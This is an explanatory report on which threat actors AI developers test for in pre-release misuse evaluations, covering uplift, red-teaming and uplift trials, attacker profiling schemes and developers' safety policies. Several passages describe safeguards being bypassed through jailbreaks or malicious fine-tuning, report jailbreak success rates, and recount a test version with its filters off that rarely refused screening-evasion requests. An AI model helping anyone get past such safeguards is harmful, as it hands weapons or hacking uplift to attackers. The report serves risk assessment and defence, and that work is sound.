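# Which threat actors AI developers should test for before releasing a model

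## What does it mean to choose a threat actor for a misuse evaluation?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, run misuse evaluations before release to test whether the models would help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. A threat actor is a person, group or state that might deliberately use a model for harm. Every misuse evaluation depends on an assumption about who the threat actor is, whether or not the testers have written it down.

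The results help a developer decide whether to open the model to everyone, restrict it to vetted customers, publish its trained parameters for anyone to download and modify, or hold it back while engineers add protections, known as safeguards. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, held a model back in November 2026. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January did not satisfy him. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* surveys current practice, including filtering training data, further training after the main run (which can teach a model to refuse harmful requests), monitoring use and controlling access.

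How strong safeguards need to be depends on whom they must stop, so a developer needs a threat model, which is an explicit description of who might cause which harm, by what steps, and with what help from the AI model. In its draft guidelines *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the US standards agency NIST asks developers to write threat models before training. It adds that one ability may require several threat models, since a criminal organisation and a nation state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently.

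*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice of threat actor changes which skills are worth testing. In its example, a hypothetical decision-maker worries that software developers with no security training could use a model to attack critical infrastructure, then narrows the concern to developers employed at the site. The evaluation doesn't need to test general programming, because these developers can already program. It also doesn't need to test research on the target from outside, as it would for an attacker who didn't work there. It does need to test the ability to move from machine to machine inside the network while running malicious code, and the threshold for danger is doing so without standard security software noticing.

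Two further terms describe what the tests try to measure. Uplift is the increase in what an actor can achieve with the model over what the same actor can achieve without it. Researchers also use the word for ordinary gains in productivity, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming the system, the outcome, the population and the comparison every time. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. Getting from uplift to risk takes more information: Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's report on developers' practice, mentions the number of potential actors, their likelihood of pursuing harm and their chance of success in real conditions. A rough version for one type of actor is

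marginal risk ≈ N × a × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where N is the number of such actors, a the chance that any one of them tries, p₁ and p₀ the chances of success with and without the released model, and H the harm a success would do. The bracket is the uplift. A small uplift spread over very many people can therefore matter as much as a large one for a handful of specialists. The formula is too simple in at least one respect, since it holds a fixed, and NIST points out that a model may also make a daunting project look manageable and so tempt more people to start.

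### Three kinds of test

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts misuse evaluations for weapons and hacking into three methods. One of these, automated assessment, gives the model questions or multi-step tasks and scores the answers with little human involvement. A well-known set has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists on problems that come up in virology laboratories. Such tests are easy to repeat on the next model, but they miss how a person would work with a model over several exchanges. The scoring rule also implies a type of attacker, since someone who can try a task a hundred times to get one success has more patience and money than someone who can try only five times.

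In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Unlike a fixed question set, they can follow up on vague answers and notice wrong ones. The findings depend heavily on who the specialists are and what resources they have. If a virologist extracts a good protocol, that doesn't show that a beginner could, because a beginner might not know which answers to distrust.

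Human uplift trials compare people who have the model with similar people who do not. In one trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with internet search alone. Trials come closest to measuring uplift directly, but they are slow and expensive. They also make the task easier than it would be for a real attacker because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, the organisers supply a clear goal and perhaps a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

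### Testing ability and testing safeguards

Testers can examine a model with its safeguards off or on. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), tests of dangerous capability show whether safeguards are necessary, and red-teaming the safeguards shows whether they are sufficient.

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so developers keep special versions that seldom refuse for capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum explains that even attackers with few resources can often get past refusals, either with jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) or with some basic further training. Testers then try to bring out the model's full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training, which is called elicitation. The actor assumption in a capability test concerns what the attacker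 already knows and owns, and how much that person could get out of a model that answers freely.

A safeguard test needs a different description of the same attacker, covering their skill at getting round protections, their time and money, and their level of access to the model. These have little to do with biology, and someone may be excellent at jailbreaking but unable to grow a culture. Red teams also usually have less time than a determined attacker, so Shah and colleagues propose making up for this, for instance by telling them exactly how the safeguards work or loosening the thresholds at which the safeguards act.

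SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one model with and without its safeguards. About three weeks before the model's release on November 17, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity group, several versions of it: one without any biological safeguards, one with only the outer filters switched off, and others with the full protection customers would get. In a test about evading screening, the fully protected versions refused every request, but an early version without the outer filters rarely refused. An attacker who got past the filters would therefore have met few refusals. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. Whether the gap was serious depends on whether the attacker being considered could have got past the filters.

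An attacker's persistence matters just as much. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made fifty would succeed at least once about half the time against the first model and about 95% of the time against the second. Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring may close the account long before the fiftieth, but a one-attempt score still measures only the risk from an attacker who gives up after one failure.

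### One model, three actors

Suppose a model is exceptionally good at working out why a laboratory procedure for growing a virus has failed, but no better than a textbook at everything else. The model is close to harmless in the hands of a beginner, who has no laboratory, materials or practice at the bench and so can't act on a correct diagnosis. A trained biologist with bad intentions and access to a bench may have been stuck at this step for months, and the model gets them past it. A state laboratory employs people who could have made the diagnosis themselves, so the model saves it perhaps a few days.

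*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each actor as standing on a ladder with some rungs already in place (expertise, money, equipment, materials). The harm becomes feasible at a certain height, and a model matters to the extent that it supplies the rungs a particular actor lacks. NIST similarly says that, for chemical and biological weapons, access to a model changes less when an actor would probably succeed without it.

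Which actor is most worrying depends on what the model is good at, so it is not always the trained biologist. A model that taught basic technique but gave no advanced help would help the beginner most and the biologist hardly at all. A model that could design an agent nobody had made before might matter most to the state laboratory, which has the staff and equipment to build and test it. Developers learn what a model is good at partly from the tests themselves.

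In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, report a large trial of how much a model helps people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. They generally excluded the least and most skilled people. They argue that people with no relevant training could not act on the model's guidance. They also argue that experts could already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect, and that most developers' policies are concerned with people whom a model newly enables. The argument about inflation is weak, because a control group of equally skilled experts would show what experts can do unaided, and the comparison would subtract it. The argument from policy is sounder, but it justifies the choice only if the policies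 focus on the right people.

### What the assumed actor settles

Once testers have fixed on an actor, four features of the evaluation should follow:

- who takes part
- how much elicitation the testers use
- what they compare the model with
- which result they count as dangerous

The participants stand in for the attacker. For the chemical and biological parts of their trial, Gupta and colleagues wanted people who had taken at least one college-level course in the subject but had not completed a degree in it. They asked each participant to plan as a lone attacker who had $7,500 and sought at least 100 casualties. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that a truly representative group is probably impossible to recruit, and predicts that most such studies will rely on college students, who tend to be motivated and used to AI. Recruiting is even harder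 when the attacker is a team of specialists or a state programme, because suitable stand-ins are few and expensive.

Elicitation should reflect what the attacker could do. A beginner might try common prompts and jailbreaks found online, while a group with money and engineers could build tools around the model, run it many times and, if it had the parameters, train it further. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as requiring elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors. OpenAI's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is to aim for the high end of what the assumed adversary could extract, including by further training if the company will publish the parameters. OpenAI also treats the results of any single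 round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users keep finding better techniques after release. In a trial with people, elicitation also depends on how much time they have. Participants in the Amazon study had six hours for a first plan, and the organisers reminded the graders that a real adversary might have weeks or months.

An evaluation should compare the model with whatever the actor would otherwise use. A student might use a search engine, while a biologist also has colleagues and specialist software. Gupta and colleagues gave their control group internet access through a traditional search engine, so their result shows what the model adds to the web. Measuring marginal risk would also require a comparison with the AI models that anyone could already use. If those models are useful, the marginal risk is smaller than the result suggests.

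The choice of threat actor also affects the threshold between a tolerable result and a dangerous one. The Amazon team counted uplift as material if the model improved some measure of the plans by at least a tenth of its scale, with statistical significance, both when participants wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. It also set thresholds from historical data. Of 387 recorded chemical plots by non-state actors, 214 ended in the use of an agent, so the threshold for chemical plans was an average expert estimate of 55% that they would lead to delivery of a weapon. The model crossed every threshold only for radiological weapons, and Amazon changed its training and filters before wider release. A record of non-state plots is a sensible benchmark for a lone attacker but is of very little use for assessing a government programme. A rule described by the Frontier Model Forum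 is similarly limited to certain actors. It counts a novice performing well below expert level, even with the model's help, as evidence of low risk. A trained biologist starts at roughly expert level, so the threshold would have to be higher.

The most disputed choice is whether to test for the few states that can build a model near the frontier or direct companies to build one. Some argue that developers can leave these states out because a state with a comparable model gains little from a release. Others reply that a released model can give a state abilities it lacks, mainly because the state can train its own models on the released model's outputs.

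## How can a threat actor be described precisely enough to test for?

Two teams testing whether the same model would help a "low-skilled" attacker plan a chemical attack could easily reach opposite conclusions. One might recruit people who last studied chemistry at school, give them an afternoon and mark the only plan they have time to write. The other might recruit chemistry undergraduates, give them two weeks and mark the best of several drafts. Both could honestly say they had tested a low-skilled attacker. "Well-resourced" is even vaguer, since it fits both a group that can rent a laboratory bench and a government that can build a laboratory. Zhang collected the wording of twelve developers' policies and found that several use labels like these without defining them.

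Something similar happened in finance, where six large agencies rate companies on their environmental and social conduct. Zhang cites a 2022 study that found correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71 between the agencies' ratings. It attributed 38% of the divergence to the agencies assessing different attributes. The researchers had to build a common scheme after the fact before they could compare the ratings. Misuse evaluations could diverge in the same way, and people would probably be less likely to notice, because developers often disclose little about how they run these evaluations.

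### RAND's five tiers

RAND, an American research organisation, needed a common description of attackers for its study of how AI companies could stop thieves from copying a model's weights (its trained parameters). The study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), sorts attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity", drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and applies them to the theft of research techniques.

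| Tier | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the organisation |
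| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The titles are illustrations, and the definition takes precedence where the two conflict. The figures describe a single operation, so the same actor can fall under different levels. A capable hacking group belongs in OC2 when it sends out untargeted attacks. The most capable nations can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and OC5 covers the handful of operations that matter most to them.

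OC3 is much more useful to a tester than "well-resourced", because ten professionals, several months and $1 million give some idea of how hard to test the model. But RAND combines skill, staff, money and time into a single scale, which it acknowledges is a simplification. For example, a disgruntled employee has far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, and the two share a tier only because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

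A single scale causes few problems when choosing how strong security measures should be, since measures that stop well-funded experts will usually stop weaker attackers too. It is less suitable for measuring uplift, because how much a model helps an attacker depends on what that attacker lacks. The definitions are also about hacking, so they can't be used to describe how well someone can grow a biological virus.

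### Separating skill from resources

Security analysts already had a vocabulary that describes skill and resources separately. OASIS Open (2021), a standards body, publishes STIX, a common language for exchanging information about cyberattacks. STIX lists twelve types of actor, such as activist, spy and disgruntled insider; seven roles, such as sponsor and malware author; and seven levels of sophistication, from people who run tools they don't understand to states that plant weaknesses in commercial products before anyone buys them. A companion list, *Attack Resource Level*, runs from a lone individual to a national government. OASIS Open separates sophistication from resources because a highly skilled attacker may have almost no money, while an unskilled one may have the resources of a crime ring.

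The separation breaks down near the top, where the definition of an "innovator" includes being well funded and working in a team. Analysts mainly use STIX to label and share reports of attacks, and its levels don't specify hours or dollar amounts that a tester could apply.

Zhang's scheme takes ideas from both RAND and STIX and describes an attacker by six attributes, each with its own tiers.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
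|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts models through existing interfaces | Runs and controls its own models | Builds tools and automated workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Has some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Carries out and troubleshoots work alone | Has intuitive mastery, innovates |
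| Organisational capacity (C) | One person, or a cluster of 2–4 | About 4–12, informal leader | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, lasting institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities | No such tier |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
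| Time horizon (T) | Under 24 hours | 24 hours–1 week | 1 week–1 month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

Technical sophistication means skill with AI models, while skill with the weapon counts as domain knowledge. Infrastructure covers what the attacker already has, and financial capacity covers what they could still buy. The time horizon includes preparation. A profile consists of one tier from each row of the table, or a range of tiers where the developer is unsure. It does not include the attacker's identity or cause. The table allows 12,500 profiles, far too many to test, so a developer still has to decide which ones matter.

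### Where the boundaries come from

Zhang set the dollar boundaries by looking at what attackers have spent. The main source is a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Individual cases mark the other tiers. The woman who stabbed the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 spent at most about $75, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. The Conti group's ransomware campaigns fall in the $1 million to $10 million tier. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in 1995, falls above that tier, having spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme. Zhang then checked the tiers against current prices and put large-scale malicious fine-tuning (further training of a model to remove its refusals or strengthen a dangerous ability) in the same tier as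 Conti.

For the time threat actors spend on an attack, Zhang uses one dataset on terrorism and one on hacking. The American Terrorism Study covers 1,360 cases from 1980 to 2016, of which 272 have usable dates. About 5% of those plots took less than a day to plan, one in five took ten days or less, and a quarter took 286 days or more. The hacking data come from the security firm Mandiant, which measures how long intruders stay in a network before someone detects them. In 2025 the median was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, and about 12% lasted more than six months.

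Zhang acknowledges that the datasets cover different phases of an attack, since the terrorism figures describe preparation and the Mandiant figures start once the intruder is inside. Detection time also depends on how alert the victim is, so it is a poor guide to an attacker's patience. The tiers divide the terrorism cases unevenly, with at least a quarter in the top tier and about one in twenty in the bottom tier. Zhang kept the short tiers because AI may reduce the time an attack takes. This is reasonable, but it means the boundaries are based partly on expectations as well as data.

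The organisational tiers are based on a study of how 254 terrorist groups organised themselves between 1970 and 2007. Each tier adds one feature to the tier below: a leader, then defined roles, then central command, then knowledge that survives the departure of individuals. The infrastructure tiers depend on whether the attacker can access restricted equipment, whether anyone else can take it away, and how large the facilities are. Zhang adapted the STIX levels to AI to describe technical sophistication, and checked them against university and online courses.

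Domain knowledge is the most contested of the six. Its tiers draw on research into tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and can't fully write down, and on the view that a lack of it has held back weapons programmes. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that view. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and they warn that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge may be falsely reassuring. A single case involving explosives is weak evidence about growing viruses. But if they are right, the skill gap between someone who can follow a protocol and someone who can troubleshoot alone is smaller than the tiers suggest, and a test that excludes less skilled attackers could miss real risk.

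### Two worked profiles

Zhang's example for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms is a radicalised graduate researcher with the profile S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4. This person has graduate training in microbiology, works alone, can use a shared university laboratory and has very little money, but has pursued the aim for several months. Because this person already knows the subject, Zhang recommends using multi-step tasks to test whether the model helps with planning and logistics, and spending less effort on factual questions. The test participants should be doctoral or postdoctoral researchers, since second-year undergraduates would know too little.

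This profile is a far more specific instruction than any label could give, and specific enough that checking it reveals problems. According to the description, the researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which is tier 1 for technical sophistication, but the profile lists tier 2, which is for people who run their own models. The difference matters to a tester because a tier 2 attacker could download an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify) and use it where no developer can monitor the conversation, while a tier 1 attacker has to get past a company's filters.

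The choice of postdoctoral researchers as participants is also questionable. The profile describes someone who can plan an approach (P3), but many postdoctoral researchers can also carry out and troubleshoot the work alone (P4). If a model were most useful for diagnosing failed experiments, these researchers might gain little from it in a trial, even though the attacker in the profile would gain a great deal.

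The other example is a small criminal group that breaks into computers for money, with the profile S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2. It has five members, an informal leader, attack tools bought on the market and rented infrastructure, and it wants to be paid within days. Its members have reasonable funds and some skill with AI but know little about any particular target. Zhang expects a model to help them most by filling gaps in their knowledge, so the test should run over several consecutive sessions and measure whether the model speeds up research on a target and lowers the expertise an attack requires.

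The description and the tiers disagree here too. The description calls the actor's fluency with AI "intermediate", which is Zhang's name for tier 2, but the profile assigns tier 3. Rented infrastructure also fits poorly in a tier for attackers who own what they use, because a provider can cut off their access.

The security company Trend Micro classes a criminal business as small if it has one to five staff and takes in less than $500,000 a year. This is broadly in line with Zhang's headcount and budget, although revenue is not the same as money available for the next attack. In its data, a typical small group has a team leader, a coder, a support worker and a network administrator, but in Zhang's tiers defined roles appear only in groups of at least twelve. Small groups can evidently have specialised roles, so a tester who relied on Zhang's tier might give every participant the same task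 when the real group would split the work.

All of these errors are fixable. Nobody could have found them in the phrase "moderately capable actor", which would fit both profiles.

### A profile for a state programme

Zhang gives no example of a state, but the table can be used to describe one. A hypothetical government biological weapons programme might have several hundred staff, its own high-containment laboratories, $200 million a year, no deadline, and a small AI team that adapts open-weight models to its needs. Its profile would be S4, P5, C5, I4, F5, T5.

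This profile rules out tests with students and makes a short question set nearly irrelevant, because the programme's staff already know the answers. The testers should train the model further, as the programme would, and spend heavily on running it. Their participants should be experienced specialists working in teams over months. The testers should look for a contribution from the model that these specialists couldn't have made themselves in a similar time. Few developers could afford such a realistic trial, but they can still use the profile to see how far a cheaper test falls short.

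The profile does not show whether the state could build a comparable system, meaning a model about as capable for the harm in question as the one up for release. Tier 4 of technical sophistication covers everyone who can change a model's weights, from a hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model to a laboratory that trains one from scratch. The top infrastructure tier is similarly broad, and its examples include both high-containment laboratories and frontier-scale computing. A state with excellent biologists and a modest AI team could therefore have the same profile as one that also trains models near the frontier. Anyone who wants to leave out states that can build a comparable system would need to tell these two apart.

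An earlier scheme from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, handles this better. As Zhang summarises it, the 2024 scheme separates individuals from groups and grades each on AI research, training foundation models (large general-purpose models), customising existing models, and biological research. The state programme above would score high on biology, fairly high on customisation and low on training. The centre designed its scheme for biological misuse, so a team testing for cyberattacks would have to adapt it. A row for access to a comparable system would be a sensible addition to Zhang's table.

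The funding tiers have a similar problem. The over-$10 million tier includes both Aum Shinrikyo, with $69 million, and the US Department of Defense, which budgeted more than fifty times as much for cyber operations in 2020 (at least $3.7 billion, according to RAND). States in between matter in practice, because in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes this warning, but the tiers don't distinguish such a programme from a superpower's.

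A government also has advantages that its budget doesn't reflect, such as the legal cover and power to intercept communications that RAND includes in its two highest tiers. Unlike a sect, which has to hide its purchases from the police, a state programme may have police support, and none of Zhang's rows covers this difference. Cost is also a misleading measure of states because, as RAND notes, they build tools and access once and use them many times, so one more attack may cost them little. Zhang's division between existing infrastructure and available money helps with this problem if testers consider both.

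The evidence is weakest for these actors. The terrorism studies behind the organisational tiers contain nothing that corresponds to the highest tier, and Zhang calls the top financial tier preliminary. RAND's experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the lower tiers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on public cases are probably too low.

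### What capacity leaves out

All six attributes describe what an attacker could do. In the rough formula for marginal risk given earlier, a profile helps estimate the uplift, but not the number of attackers or the chance that each one tries. A developer with a complete profile of the graduate researcher, for example, would still not know how many such people exist.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts the results of capability tests into estimates of risk, using a simple model that draws on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. One input is the number of people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering who would become able to synthesise pathogens with an AI system's help. Experts still disagree about how seriously to take lone attackers, and describing a lone attacker's budget in more detail will not resolve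 that disagreement.

Deterrence matters too, particularly for states. A government may be the actor most able to make a biological weapon and still be among the least likely to use one, because other governments could find out and retaliate. An isolated extremist may have no such worry, so the government might not pose the greatest risk even if it has the greatest capacity. Deterrence looks much weaker in cyberspace, at least for operations short of open destruction. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The same state could therefore deserve a low priority in a biological evaluation and a high one in a cyber evaluation, even though its profile is nearly the same in both.

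Zhang deliberately leaves out intent because the aim is to describe the capacities that would help someone do harm with AI. That seems right for running a test, because a participant's instructions depend much more on the attacker's skills and budget than on how many such attackers exist. To decide which attackers to test for, a developer also needs an argument about their numbers and motives, and should publish it with the profile.

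Zhang argues that developers can use a standard scheme for describing threat actors even if they never agree on a threat model, because shared descriptions make disagreements visible without settling them. If one developer tests for attackers with up to $1 million and another for attackers with $10 million, an alarming result from the second may be due to the attacker's larger budget rather than any difference between the models, and anyone who could see both profiles would know to check for this.

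Zhang compares this to medicine and economics, where researchers often commit to an analysis plan before they see their data so they can't adjust it to suit the results. Under the proposal, developers would set out all six attributes in their safety policies and explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched them. Outside auditors would check both, and a public registry would list which tiers had been tested, with dangerous details removed.

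The reply is persuasive for attackers in the lower and middle tiers, where a difference of opinion would usually show up as a different profile. It is less persuasive for states, because two developers could disagree about whether to worry about a superpower or a much poorer government and still register identical profiles. Splitting the top financial tier, perhaps at the $1 billion that RAND uses for OC5, and adding a row for comparable systems would fix much of this.

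## Which actors do developers' safety policies name?

Many large AI developers have published a frontier safety policy, in which they promise to restrict access to a model, strengthen its safeguards or hold it back if it has certain dangerous capabilities. These policies became common after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. They often specify an attacker as well as a capability, because a promise to act when a model could help make a biological weapon is vague until readers know whom it would help.

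Zhang recorded how twelve developers described attackers in the policies in force on April 21, 2026. Anthropic has revised its policy three times since then. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from April. The table compares these two policies with the wording Zhang collected from five other large developers.

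| Developer and date of policy | Chemical and biological harm | Cyber harm | Are states covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; for new weapons, a "well-resourced team" | No cyber threshold | Only in recommendations to the industry on automated research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" actors (High); an expert (Critical) | Thresholds describe the attack; the policy also mentions "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers" | Not named; the biological part mentions "non-state actors" |
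| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" | Yes, for cyber harm |
| Meta, April 2026 | Small cells of low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups of high skill; groups with extensive resources | Scenarios describe the attack, its cost and its speed | Yes, in a general statement; no scenario specifies a state |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | A medium-skilled actor; an expert with a PhD | From a low-skilled actor to a "well-resourced and expert actor" | Not named |
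| Amazon, February 2025 | "A non-subject matter expert" | A moderately skilled actor with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Not named |
| xAI, December 2025 | No actor | No actor | Not named |

None of this wording expressly excludes states. Companies that leave states out do so by describing only weaker actors. OpenAI comes closest to excluding states by referring to non-state actors.

### Stronger attackers, newer weapons

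OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of concern, High and Critical. For biological and chemical harm, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help novices ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

OpenAI thus pairs each attacker with a weapon they probably couldn't make alone. Many people have some technical training, so a model that taught them to make a known agent would add many possible attackers. An expert may already be able to make a known agent, so a model would add most by helping with something no one has made before.

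Anthropic similarly sets two thresholds. The lower one concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering who want to make or obtain an existing type of weapon and use it. The higher one concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon.

This leaves a gap where a trained biologist wants help producing a known agent. The hypothetical model that was good only at diagnosing failed virus cultures could provide that help, but a novice couldn't use it and the agent isn't new. On a literal reading, the model might therefore stay below both of OpenAI's levels and both of Anthropic's.

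Meta fills the gap by defining three outcomes instead of two:

- Small cells with low or moderate skill gain access to known weapons of medium impact, either by succeeding at complex laboratory work or by making an otherwise weak attack worse.
- Well-resourced groups with high skill gain access to weapons as dangerous as the worst known agents, either by scaling up production or by improving a lesser agent.
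- A group with extensive resources develops a new biological agent meaningfully faster than it otherwise would.

The malicious biologist fits the second outcome if the biological agent is dangerous enough and the biologist has a capable group. A skilled person working alone fits none of the three outcomes very well.

Meta also lists the abilities a model would need in each case. For the small cells, these include summarising technical material for non-experts. The lists for skilled groups omit this and include running biological design software instead. This detail is useful, and few other companies provide it. But Meta doesn't define low, moderate or high skill, and a "group with extensive resources" could be anything from a rich sect to a superpower.

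Microsoft gives a STEM education as an example of a medium-skilled actor's background, and a PhD in a related field as an example of an expert's. In the wording Zhang collected, Amazon names only non-experts for chemical and biological harm, which fits the participants Amazon's researchers chose for their trial. A model that helped only trained biologists would therefore not meet Amazon's biological threshold.

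Google DeepMind chose its actors because it expects those with low to medium resources to gain the most from a model's help with weapons of mass destruction. It adds that such actors are unlikely to be very capable of stealing the model itself. The reason is plausible for a model that explains existing knowledge, because a poorly resourced group lacks more of that knowledge. It would be weaker for a model that could design new chemical or biological agents, since a poor group might have no means of making them.

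For cyber harm, Google DeepMind mentions well-resourced states. Treating the two harms differently makes sense if deterrence is weaker in cyberspace. Whether the company's policy covers states therefore depends on the harm. There is also no single answer for Anthropic's and Meta's policies, though for other reasons.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has changed its description of capable attackers several times, and its changelog records most of the changes. In October 2024 it dropped some fixed testing rules, such as using 1% of a model's computing budget for elicitation, and instead required testers to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries. This made the choice of adversary much more important, because testers could apply a fixed percentage without deciding who the adversary was.

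Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added states in March 2025, when version 2.1 set a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This category falls between an individual with a science degree and a superpower. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold.

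Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem: if one careful developer pauses while others carry on without protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

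The wording for novel weapons changed as well. According to Zhang, the April 2026 version gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example of a threat actor and did not mention a state. Anthropic revised this threshold again in May to bring it closer to the threat model it was concerned about, and the July version lists no further change to it.

A model now crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon without recruiting one of the few leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic suggests that there might be hundreds of these specialists. Its example of a well-resourced team is one with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned PhDs at top international programmes. The weapon must be capable of causing consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

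Anthropic's new threshold is not obviously laxer than the state threshold it replaced, although a sceptic might suspect that Anthropic dropped the old one because its models were about to cross it. A team with a few million dollars lacks more than a typical government programme does, so a model could give the team decisive help while adding little to the government's work. In that case the new threshold would take effect earlier than the old one. It could also take effect later. A government that already employs several world-leading specialists doesn't need a substitute for one, but it might benefit greatly from a model that let it pursue fifty projects at once. The new threshold doesn't describe that kind of help.

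The new wording is easier to turn into a test because it gives a rough budget, a level of training and what the team lacks. An evaluator would know to recruit recent PhDs as stand-ins and to leave out leading specialists, because the model is supposed to replace them. A small state programme could still fit the example, since Anthropic doesn't specify who the team works for.

The most powerful states now appear in a different part of the policy, on automated research. It covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, excellent research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. At that point, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that its models don't greatly raise the chance of anyone causing a catastrophe, including users backed by "top-tier states". That phrase would include the few countries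 able to build a model near the frontier.

Anthropic doesn't explain why it includes such states only here. A likely reason is that a superpower can hire thousands of researchers, so it gains little from a model that replaces one specialist but could gain a great deal from one that replaces whole teams.

The recommendation appears in the column addressed to the industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own. Its plans for this threshold include security research, closer monitoring of its AI development and better red-teaming, but no equivalent promise about state-backed users. For now, the company evaluates only AI research, not the other fields, such as weapons development.

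An appendix makes the recommendation partly binding. If Anthropic crosses the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument of the recommended kind. If all its relevant competitors can already make such arguments, it promises to match or exceed their protections. Neither promise applies in a close race with less careful competitors.

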